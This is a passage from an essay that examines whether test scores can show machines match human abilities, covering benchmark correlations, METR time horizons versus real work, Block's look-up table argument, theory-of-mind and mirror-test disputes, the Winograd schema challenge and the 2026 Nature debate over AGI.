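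A trend that all the models share can also produce such correlations. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Models released later are better at almost everything, and in Zhu's data the release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true drop could be zero. Removing the effect of date also removes real progress, so the smaller figure is not necessarily more accurate.

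Even a strong general factor among models would not be enough for a comparison with people, because a correlation between models' rankings on two tests doesn't show how their scores compare with people's on either. Suppose people average 80% on both an arithmetic test and a planning test, while three models score 90, 95 and 99% in arithmetic and 20, 30 and 40% in planning. The models rank in the same order on both tests, yet all three are better than people at arithmetic and far worse at planning. We could infer from a human-level arithmetic score that a machine plans as well as a person only if we knew that machines that match people in arithmetic also match them in planning.

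### Whether scores predict real work

The same gap between ranking and level appears when people use test scores to forecast what AI can do at work. Many of these forecasts rest on METR's time horizon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published on tasks their own researchers give to AI agents. Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI's agents the task length was 16 minutes, which Naam had adjusted upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times longer, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times longer.

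Not all of this gap is a failure of the test. The longer figures are extrapolated from Epoch AI's index of general capability, where a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of METR's horizon. In the chart Naam reproduces, the longest horizon at 80% success is four hours. The human times also measure different things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project may be much faster, up to ten times by one estimate that Naam cites. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, benchmark-based estimates would still be three to four times too long.

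The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success in October at 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. From much the same evidence, one person could say that agents can handle 15-minute tasks and another that they can handle nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours. The stricter figure suits work that nobody will check, while the looser one suits work where failures are easy to spot and the task is easy to redo.

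OpenAI's figures also suggest that the kind of work affects agents' success at least as much as its length does. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single time horizon averages over differences like these.

METR's latest results support part of Naam's criticism. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.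 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training offers a likely explanation. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Benchmark tasks also tend to be ones that a program can check, so models get the most practice at the kind of work that benchmarks sample. People's experience is not skewed in this way. Like the wording cue in the example above, being easy to check could then raise a machine's score without raising its ability at the work the test is supposed to represent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but it warns that these are concentrated in programming and mathematics and that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

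In a study of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attached the same caveat to this estimate, warning that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't judge by how much, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

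Naam goes further than METR by arguing that real-world ability is also growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply. He relies on OpenAI's figures at the 80% level for a short period, June to October. But from March to October, the agents' success on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%. Benchmark scores and real work are both improving, so the scores may well be a fair guide to the direction of progress, but they are a much poorer guide to how long a task one can safely give an agent.

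### Whether to stop giving machines human tests

Some researchers would stop using human tests to compare machines with people. Tom Sühr and colleagues proposed this in a 2025 paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. The proposal has merit, because psychologists developed and checked their tests on people, and some of the evidence that the tests are valid doesn't carry over to machines. Freiesleben does not go as far, but agrees that we can't simply give a model an established intelligence test such as the Wechsler scales, because many conditions of validity depend on who takes the test. For example, a model may have read the items during training.

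But new tests would need validation too, and a test made only for machines could not show whether a machine matches people, because that comparison requires giving both groups the same task. It is better to keep the shared tasks and ask for evidence that they support the comparison.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) write the inference from test scores to a conclusion as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M(F) of a set of models, together with additional assumptions A, imply the conclusion I. Some assumptions are purely statistical. If the items are a large random sample and played no part in training the model, its score is a good estimate of how it would do on more items of the same kind. Wider conclusions need further assumptions. For ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into categories, they distinguish the claim that models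 will do well on other collections of images from the claim that models are getting better at image classification in general, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Their procedure has four steps: state the intended conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For the machine that scored 68% on the test with the wording cue, the intended conclusion is that it reasons as well as an average person. One condition is that the items work alike for machines and people, and the results for the two halves of the test show that they don't. The conclusion therefore has to be narrowed to the items without the cue, on which the machine scores 41% and people score 68%. Even the narrower conclusion holds only if nothing else in those items puts the machine at a disadvantage.

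## Passing a test without the ability: theory of mind tests and the mirror test

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answers without using the ability, such as answering from a wording cue, and it fails when the items are suitably changed. People who accept that a machine passed but reject the test as evidence of the ability usually suspect a shortcut. They can check by changing the items, as psychologists who study children and animals have done for decades. But one philosophical argument describes a machine that lacks the ability and would still pass however the items were changed.

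### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge might type. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because a typist can produce only so many strings of letters in an hour. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

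The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine could reply sensibly to anything a judge typed within the hour.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block supports the second premise by pointing out that a programmer had already thought of every joke the machine prints. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The man's play looks brilliant, but it is no evidence that he is good at chess.

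Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He would count Martians as intelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals, even if their minds worked on quite different principles. He rules out only machines that perform very simple operations on an enormous memory, and he admits that he can't say what the richer processing of an intelligent system consists of. The second premise is therefore a judgement about one extreme case and gives little guidance on less extreme ones.

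The obvious objection to the first premise is that nobody could build the table. Using figures he calls arbitrary, Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A more compact version of the machine stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of conversations depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but that still makes 10⁷⁵⁰. By the judge's sixth sentence, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which physicists put at roughly 10⁸⁰.

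Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. That would be enough to refute a definition of "intelligent" as able to reply sensibly, since a single imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. But people who test machines usually treat a pass as evidence, and evidence can be good without being a guarantee, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though smoke machines exist.

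For existing systems, the size of the table counts in favour of the test. No computer could store more than a tiny part of it, so a system that replies sensibly throughout a long and unpredictable conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole replies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an explosion in the number of possibilities. Block answered that Dennett had conceded his point by setting a condition on what happens inside the machine. He added that human brains may only postpone the explosion, in which case a strict version of the definition would count people as unintelligent. These objections apply to the definition, but Dennett's condition is still useful for weighing evidence, because good replies are more informative about a system whose memory is too small to hold them all.

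Block also mentions a machine that combines a fairly small stock of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He thinks it might do as well as an ordinary person, who misreads questions and gets bored. A real system that lacked the ability would be much more likely to resemble this hybrid than the complete table. Unlike the table, the hybrid eventually runs out of stored replies and tricks, so testers may find questions that expose it.

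### False-belief tasks and Kosinski's dilemma

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief task. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who says "the basket" seems to have kept track of what Sally believes, instead of answering "the box" from their own knowledge. In another version, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, reads the label. The child has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag.

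In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Michal Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of language models. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, comparable to children of three and a half, and the second solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 solved 90%. As far as Kosinski knew, nobody had designed the models to do this. He suggested that the ability emerged as a by-product of learning language, because human writing often describes people with differing beliefs, and a system that keeps track of those beliefs will predict the text better.

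*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) summarizes the dilemma that Kosinski drew from these results. Either we accept that the tasks are valid and concede that the models have theory of mind, or we have to re-examine, and perhaps abandon, tests that psychologists have long used on children.

### Ullman's altered stories

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, thought the dilemma was premature because the models had not really passed. He took two of Kosinski's stories, both of which GPT-3.5 had solved, and wrote four altered versions of each. The first story was the one about Sam and the popcorn. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. Each change should lead anyone who tracks beliefs to a different answer, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the old one.

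| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
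| The question is where Mark thinks the cat is | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these eight should outweigh the average, even when there are many more successes. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. We would suspect that it had memorised the easy products and never learned to multiply, rather than report that it had mastered more than 99% of multiplication.

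The altered stories also have weaknesses. When the prompt about the transparent bag ended with what Sam loves eating, instead of what she believes, the model favoured the right answer, popcorn, with a probability of 58%. An accidental double space in an earlier version of the same story had reversed that result. An extra space would not change the answer of a reader who understood Sam's situation, but such instability also makes any single answer poor evidence. The story with the phone call still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could confuse a person too. The model also failed the story in which Sam writes the label herself, which doesn't have this flaw.

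### Kosinski's controls

Kosinski rebuilt his test after this and other criticism. In the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, he objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures do not show how often a model succeeds. He also points out that failures can mislead as easily as successes. Underprivileged children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was, and a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency.

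In the new version, each task has eight stories. One is the false-belief story and three are true-belief controls, which change it slightly so that the character ends up with a correct belief. The other four repeat these with the key words swapped, so that the bag contains chocolate and the label says "popcorn". The model answers two questions about each story, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and it solves the task only if all 16 answers are right. The controls work because simple shortcuts give wrong answers somewhere:

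| Story | Sam believes | Repeat the label | Assume Sam is wrong | Say what is in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | chocolate | right | right | wrong |
| Sam looks inside | popcorn | wrong | wrong | right |
| The label is correct | popcorn | right | wrong | right |
| A cousin tells Sam | popcorn | wrong | wrong | right |

GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. With both changes, GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, so the gap between the models grew from five points to 55. Ullman was therefore right to doubt GPT-3.5's pass, which had started the dispute, but Kosinski had much better evidence for GPT-4.

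Kosinski also showed GPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which says that the bag is full of popcorn, the model predicted that Sam would call it a bag of popcorn. Its prediction shifted towards chocolate once the story mentioned the false label, and became certain when the story said that Sam doesn't look inside. A model that tracked her belief would show this pattern. Kosinski also argues, less convincingly, that the 0.98 correlation between scores on the two types of task across the 11 models is a sign of a single underlying ability. General progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 could explain this correlation, just as it could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

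The strict scoring makes the percentages hard to interpret. If errors were independent, a model that got 98% of questions right would solve about 75% of the tasks, and one that got 90% right would solve about 20%. GPT-3.5 may therefore have answered most questions correctly. Kosinski took the figure for six-year-olds from a review of 178 earlier studies, which used their own tasks and scoring, so GPT-4 and the children did not take the same test.

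Children might not have done well on the new version. In 2010 the American psychologist William Fabricius and colleagues reported that many four- and five-year-olds who pass false-belief tasks fail true-belief ones. They proposed that these children don't yet think about beliefs, but assume that a person who can't see an object will be wrong about it. Other psychologists think the true-belief question confuses children because it seems too obvious to be worth asking. Whichever explanation is right, psychologists had reasons unrelated to machines to re-examine the false-belief task.

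### A test that is sound for children and suspect for machines

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered stories, but thought that Kosinski's dilemma would fail even then, because we can accept that false-belief tasks measure theory of mind in people and still doubt that they measure it in machines. We never judge a mind from one set of answers. For example, we interpret "have a nice day" differently when a shop assistant says it than when a motion detector sets off a recording. Children learn from far less language than a model does, and we have reason to think that children and models are built differently. In the terms of the previous section, Ullman denies measurement invariance between people and machines.

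Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use the example of a robot to show how a machine can pass a test without having the ability it tests for. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's or a child's forehead and watches whether they touch it when they see their reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. It would be silly to conclude either that the robot recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

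The example shows that Kosinski's two options are not the only ones. However, we can dismiss the robot because we know its program, and nobody knows a language model that well. Ullman concedes that it is hard to know what is inside one. His argument justifies caution about a pass, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. To get such evidence, a critic has to say what the model might be doing instead and find a case where that would give a different answer from the one the ability would give.

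Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean giving the answers people give, or reaching those answers by the computations people use. They think that most studies in favour of the models rely on the first meaning and most studies against them on the second, so both sides can be right. This explains only part of the disagreement, because a model that predicts Sam will be fooled by the label on a transparent bag doesn't give the answer most people would, and so fails by the first meaning too.

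### Later evidence on language models

Ullman assumed that people would find his alterations trivial. According to Hu and colleagues, an experiment in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that people also did worse on altered stories, although the models did much worse than people. Alterations make the stories harder, for example by adding facts to combine, and a tester who doesn't also test people on the altered stories may mistake the added difficulty for a missing ability.

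The same experiment shows how a pass can mislead. In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, GPT-4 struggled with these stories, while a weaker model, LLaMA2-70B, matched or beat people. Further analysis suggested that LLaMA2-70B did well only because it was biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know. If the speaker never knows in any of the stories, a system that always answers "she didn't know" gets full marks. Adding stories in which the speaker does know would remove this advantage.

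In their letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask critics and supporters of the idea to follow students of animal behaviour, who try to rule out simpler explanations and gather several kinds of evidence. Performance jumped so suddenly in newer models that Pang and colleagues suspect developers trained them on theory of mind tasks. They propose transparent containers as a check, because a model that had only learned the pattern of the standard story would wrongly attribute a false belief to a character who can see inside.

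A failure on that check would be ambiguous for the reason Kosinski gave, and a success would now be ambiguous too, because Ullman published his transparent bag test in 2023 and later models may have trained on it. He admitted that his paper was likely to cause this problem. Hu and colleagues warn that the developers of a closed model can keep training it on the examples critics use to expose it, which can raise its score without changing its method. They recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed. Pang and colleagues want tasks with a radically different pattern, not just new names and objects.

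*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes experiments from 2025 on why models fail the altered stories. Many of the errors disappeared when researchers spelled out what the changed facts imply. For the transparent bag, that would mean stating that anyone who looks at it can see the popcorn. This supports Kosinski's suggestion that the models had trouble with the physical facts, but how strongly depends on what the researchers stated. Telling a model that "Sam sees the popcorn," rather than that "the popcorn is visible from outside," gives it part of the inference about what Sam believes as well as the physical fact.

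*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most work on theory of mind in machines has concentrated on false-belief tasks. An exception is *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), a study mainly by Google researchers. Street, Siy and colleagues wrote new questions about nested beliefs, such as what I think you believe she knows, and gave them to adults and five models. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and exceeded it at the sixth level of nesting.

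The new questions and the adult baseline make this stronger evidence than a comparison with old studies of children. The result at the sixth level is harder to interpret. People may fail there because they lose track of the sentence, not because they can't attribute beliefs, so a machine could beat them with a better memory for text. All these experiments tested models that are now several generations old, so they are more useful as examples of how to investigate theory of mind in a machine than as evidence of what the models of 2026 can do.

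### The mirror test

Animal behaviour researchers faced the same dilemma over the mirror test. In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they threatened their reflection as if it were another chimpanzee, but within a few days they used it to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until he brought the mirror back. He concluded that they recognised themselves and had a concept of self.

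Two controls support the first part of this conclusion. The chimpanzees rarely touched the marks without a mirror, so itching does not explain why they touched them when a mirror was present. Gallup also marked chimpanzees that had no experience of mirrors, and they did not reach for the marks when they saw their reflection, so seeing a red mark on a chimpanzee's face was not enough to prompt the response. Macaques never passed, even after long exposure to mirrors.

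In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to pass a version of the mirror test. They taught the birds to peck at blue dots on parts of their bodies that they could see and, separately, to peck at a place on the wall after seeing a dot there in a mirror. They then put a dot on each bird's breast and fitted a bib that kept the bird from seeing it directly. The pigeons pecked towards the dot only when they were in front of the mirror. The researchers had never rewarded them for using a mirror to find a dot on their own bodies, so the birds had combined the two skills.

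Epstein and his colleagues concluded that training could explain the behaviour without any concept of self. One attempt to replicate the result failed in 1994, but another succeeded with two pigeons in 2014. If the finding is right, either the pigeons have a self-concept or an animal can pass a mirror test without one. Gallup's chimpanzees may still have passed in a different way, because nobody had taught them the component skills and they had begun to examine themselves before he marked them. Two animals can behave alike on a test for different reasons, and we may need to know their histories to tell which reason applies. Similarly, Pang and colleagues ask whether developers trained language models on theory of mind tasks.

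The same dilemma arose in 2019, when Masanori Kohda of Osaka City University and colleagues gave the mirror test to cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish. They injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where a fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of the four marked fish scraped their throats on the floor or a rock after looking at their reflections. The fish did not scrape when the mark was transparent, when there was no mirror, or when they saw a marked fish through clear glass. The researchers asked whether we should accept that the fish are self-aware or conclude that the test does not measure self-awareness.

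The primatologist Frans de Waal rejected this choice in a commentary published the same year. He doubted that so few fish provided strong enough evidence, and noted that the injection might have irritated the skin. But he objected mainly to the assumption that an animal either has self-awareness or lacks it. Many monkeys never pass the mirror test, yet they do not treat their reflection as a stranger. De Waal suggested that self-awareness builds up in layers, and that researchers should study a wider range of responses to mirrors instead of treating one test as decisive.

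Kohda and his colleagues answered some of the doubts with a larger study in 2022. All 14 new fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror. When the researchers injected the mark deeper, fish scraped even without a mirror. Irritation can therefore cause scraping, but it does not explain why fish with the usual, shallower mark scraped only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks had no effect. One explanation is that only the brown mark looks like a parasite, which a wrasse would try to remove.

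The fish did not scrape themselves after seeing a marked companion, which counts against the objection that the sight of a parasite simply triggers scraping. In a 2023 study, fish with experience of mirrors attacked photographs of unfamiliar wrasse but not photographs of themselves. Most also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a mark there. It is increasingly hard to deny that these fish connect the image with their own bodies, but neither the mark tests nor the photograph tests can show whether they think about themselves in any richer sense.

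Failing the mirror test is as hard to interpret as passing it. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that only two of 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old touched or removed a mark on their faces. Most North American children do so by the age of two. The researchers noticed that many of the Kenyan children froze, and thought they might not know how they were expected to react to the mark. Nobody concluded that the children lacked a sense of self. If we explain children's failures this way, we have to consider similar explanations when an animal or a machine fails.

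### The Winograd schema challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to build the altered item into the test itself with the Winograd schema challenge, a test of commonsense reasoning he proposed in 2011. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A system that ignores the changed word can get only one sentence in each pair right, so it can't score above 50%. The designers also tried to avoid sentences that a system could solve by checking which words often occur together.

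In a 2016 competition, the best system scored 58%. By 2019, language models were scoring about 90%, close to the human level. A model with 90% accuracy must get both answers right in at least 80% of the pairs, so the models were responding to the changed word. Yet *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) concluded that the challenge had not been a good test of common sense. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped Levesque develop the test.

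Researchers had found flaws in the test items before the models passed. In about 13% of the items, one answer fit the rest of the sentence more naturally, for example because people repair roofs more often than trees. But even if the models got all of those items right for that reason, they would still have scored about 88% on the others. This flaw alone can't explain the pass, so rejecting the test requires other evidence, such as the same models' mistakes on other commonsense questions.

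### Evidence about how a system gets its answers

A control rules out only the shortcuts that would fail it, and a critic can always think of a more complicated one. Kosinski's controls exclude the rule "repeat the label", but not "repeat the label unless the story mentions looking inside or being told", which would fail on Ullman's transparent bag. We could add an exception for transparent bags, then one for people who can't read. With each exception, the rule comes closer to what people do, which is to work out someone's beliefs from what that person has seen and heard. If a system also handles cases that no list would have anticipated, it is hard to say what shortcut it could be using.

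For this reason, Hu and colleagues favour tests that keep the principle the same but change the situation. In the AGENT benchmark, a system might learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test then shows a character who can go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking around it. A system that has learned only about bridges will fail, but one that has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort should succeed.

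Hu and colleagues cite a study that found information about true and false beliefs in a model's internal states. This is evidence that the model does more than match surface words, but it may not use the information when it answers. A better experiment would change the internal state and check whether the answer changes to match.

Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* describes another proposal, from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and the data scientist Marco Ragni. They would first check whether a program makes the same inferences as people, then ask it to explain its reasoning, and finally examine its source code for components that work like human reasoning. The last step suits a handwritten program better than a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. A model's explanation is also weak evidence, because the model was trained on many human explanations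 and may produce a plausible one that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

People don't always use the ability a test is meant to measure either. Most adults know 7 × 8 by heart, but we don't conclude that they can't multiply. To find out whether they can, we would give them a product they haven't memorised. We should test a machine that has memorised some answers the same way, with problems that are new to it and no harder than the ones we give people.

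## Concluding that the machine has the ability

If a system keeps solving new problems after testers have ruled out the shortcuts they can think of, the simplest explanation is that it has the ability. A narrow version of this conclusion is only that the system has the ability the test measures, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A broad version is that it has general intelligence. A comparative version is that it has an ability in a different form from people's, or a different mix of strong and weak abilities.

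Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas finds no such clear separation between language and reasoning in language models. If he is right, a model could match people on a reasoning test while depending on language in a way that people don't.

People who announce that a machine has reached the human level often have evidence only for a narrower conclusion. Chen, Belkin, Leon Bergen and Danks have argued directly for the broader claim.

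### The argument of Chen and his co-authors

The four published their argument as a commentary in Nature in February 2026. As Johnson and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* report it, it has four premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. A fair standard does not demand of a machine what individual people lack.
3. Many kinds of evidence show that leading language models meet such a standard.
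4. The usual objections do not identify anything that general intelligence requires and the models lack.

They conclude that leading language models have general intelligence.

The first premise sounds safe, and the four set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, sees this as the important step. Turing defined universality precisely for computers. A universal machine, given the right program, can carry out any computation that any other machine can. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. If human intelligence is only a wide collection of abilities, "general" is a matter of degree, and we still have to ask how a machine's collection compares with ours.

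Chen and his co-authors support the second premise by pointing out that nobody knows everything or can do every cognitive task, and that few people make revolutionary discoveries. They also think that a machine need not work the way a brain does. These are fair replies to critics who demand perfection, but the premise is easy to take too far. For almost any ability, we can find an intelligent person who lacks it, so if we dropped every such ability, we would have almost nothing left to test. Chen and his co-authors avoid this by requiring both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, so someone could accept the premise and still disagree about how much a machine may lack.

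They rely on the tiers of evidence, from conversation to expert problem solving, to support the third premise. They argue that we never look inside other people's heads to check for understanding, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for the models. But weaker evidence is enough for people partly because we already know that human abilities tend to be correlated.

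Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, illustrates a related point with fruit. A glance in a grocery store is usually enough to tell that an apple was grown. If you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, it would no longer be enough. Maudlin infers that behaviour which would show intelligence in a person does not show it in a present-day computer, and adds that a look-up table like Block's could produce the same behaviour. He is right that a system's origin matters, and it justifies asking for more evidence. But a suspicious shopper can cut the apple open, and testers can try items that an imitation would be likely to fail. When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him, Maudlin said that output alone could not. Someone who takes that view needs evidence about how the system produces its answers, because benchmark scores measure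 only output.

### Their replies to objections

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which developers call hallucination. Chen and his co-authors reply that people also have false memories and biases, often assert them confidently, and are still intelligent. This refutes the idea that an intelligent system never makes such mistakes, but it doesn't answer the complaint that models make a different kind of mistake. One commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their answers are shaky, and expects that a model can't. Testers could check this by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

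One objection is that models need vast amounts of data to learn concepts that children learn from a few examples. The four answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of a skill someone already has, but many researchers think that intelligence includes the capacity to acquire new skills. If both masters took up a new game, we would bet on the faster learner. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet.

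But a model that trains slowly can still learn quickly afterwards. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, when it could keep its reasoning between moves, used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. The players had also been preparing, in a sense, for most of their lives, so it isn't obvious how to count either side's earlier experience.

Some critics think that language models have no internal representation of their surroundings, or "world model". The four reply that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, for example if someone dropped a glass bottle on concrete. Ali Hasan, another commenter, notes that this conflicts with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. If the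 book covers questions about what would happen, the man can answer those too, but Searle would still deny that he understands them. The reply therefore answers critics who expect models to get such questions wrong, but not those who think right answers aren't enough.

One objection to calling models generally intelligent is that they have no goals of their own and usually act only when a user gives them a task. Chen and his co-authors compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which we could call intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. Will Conner, who describes himself as a novice on the subject, questions this, suggesting that general intelligence may require forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Part of this is testable, and players of ARC-AGI-3 already have to work out what the goal of each game is. Tests like this don't settle whether an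 intelligent system must also start projects that nobody asked for. Chen and his co-authors say it need not, and it is hard to see what evidence would change either side's mind.

The four argue that a machine can be intelligent without a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story objects that they defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Some of those tasks involve moving around and handling things, so the alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition. They could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, or that motor control is not cognitive. Either answer is reasonable, but both make the definition easier for a language model to meet.

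Even the main critics of Chen and his co-authors accept that language models have produced correct solutions to some open problems in mathematics. This makes it hard now to defend the strong form of the claim that the models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems.

### The critics' case, and how each side fares against the other

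Those critics, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, replied in Nature. Marcus also published a longer version by the three of them, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that doing well on benchmarks is different from being robust and flexible in the real world. Developers increasingly train systems on benchmarks, or on data that closely resembles them, and the systems then do worse in settings that differ only modestly from the test. The three also accuse Chen and his co-authors of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that nobody has shown that current systems meet this standard.

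Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was stated in the material. The three present this as a difference in the underlying process, but it is also a difference in behaviour that a test could detect if it scored confidence as well as the final answer.

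This is a serious problem for Chen and his co-authors, because their case depends on many pieces of evidence adding up, which happens much more slowly if every piece has the same weakness. An olympiad medal, a PhD-level exam and a fluent conversation are different achievements, but all three involve well-specified requests in text. If models do badly when information is missing or conditions change, another exam result adds little to the case.

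The critics also understate their opponents' case. They say Chen and his three co-authors treat success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI, but the four treat it as the lowest tier of evidence and rely on the next tier up.

Chen and his co-authors' best point is that critics should hold people to the same standard as machines, and several of the critics' arguments hold up poorly when they do. For example, the critics cite an estimate that automation by AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also note that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. But these figures depend on prices and on how quickly firms change their habits, as well as on what the systems can do, and an intelligent person with a bad manager may not raise a firm's profits either.

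The charge of redefinition has some merit. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, also objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence", which people are supposed to have, to "AGI", a technical term with several definitions. Some of those definitions require much more than one person can do. But the older definitions don't settle the dispute in the critics' favour. The one they cite, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, measures intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. It sets no minimum score, so it cannot by itself show that current systems fall short.

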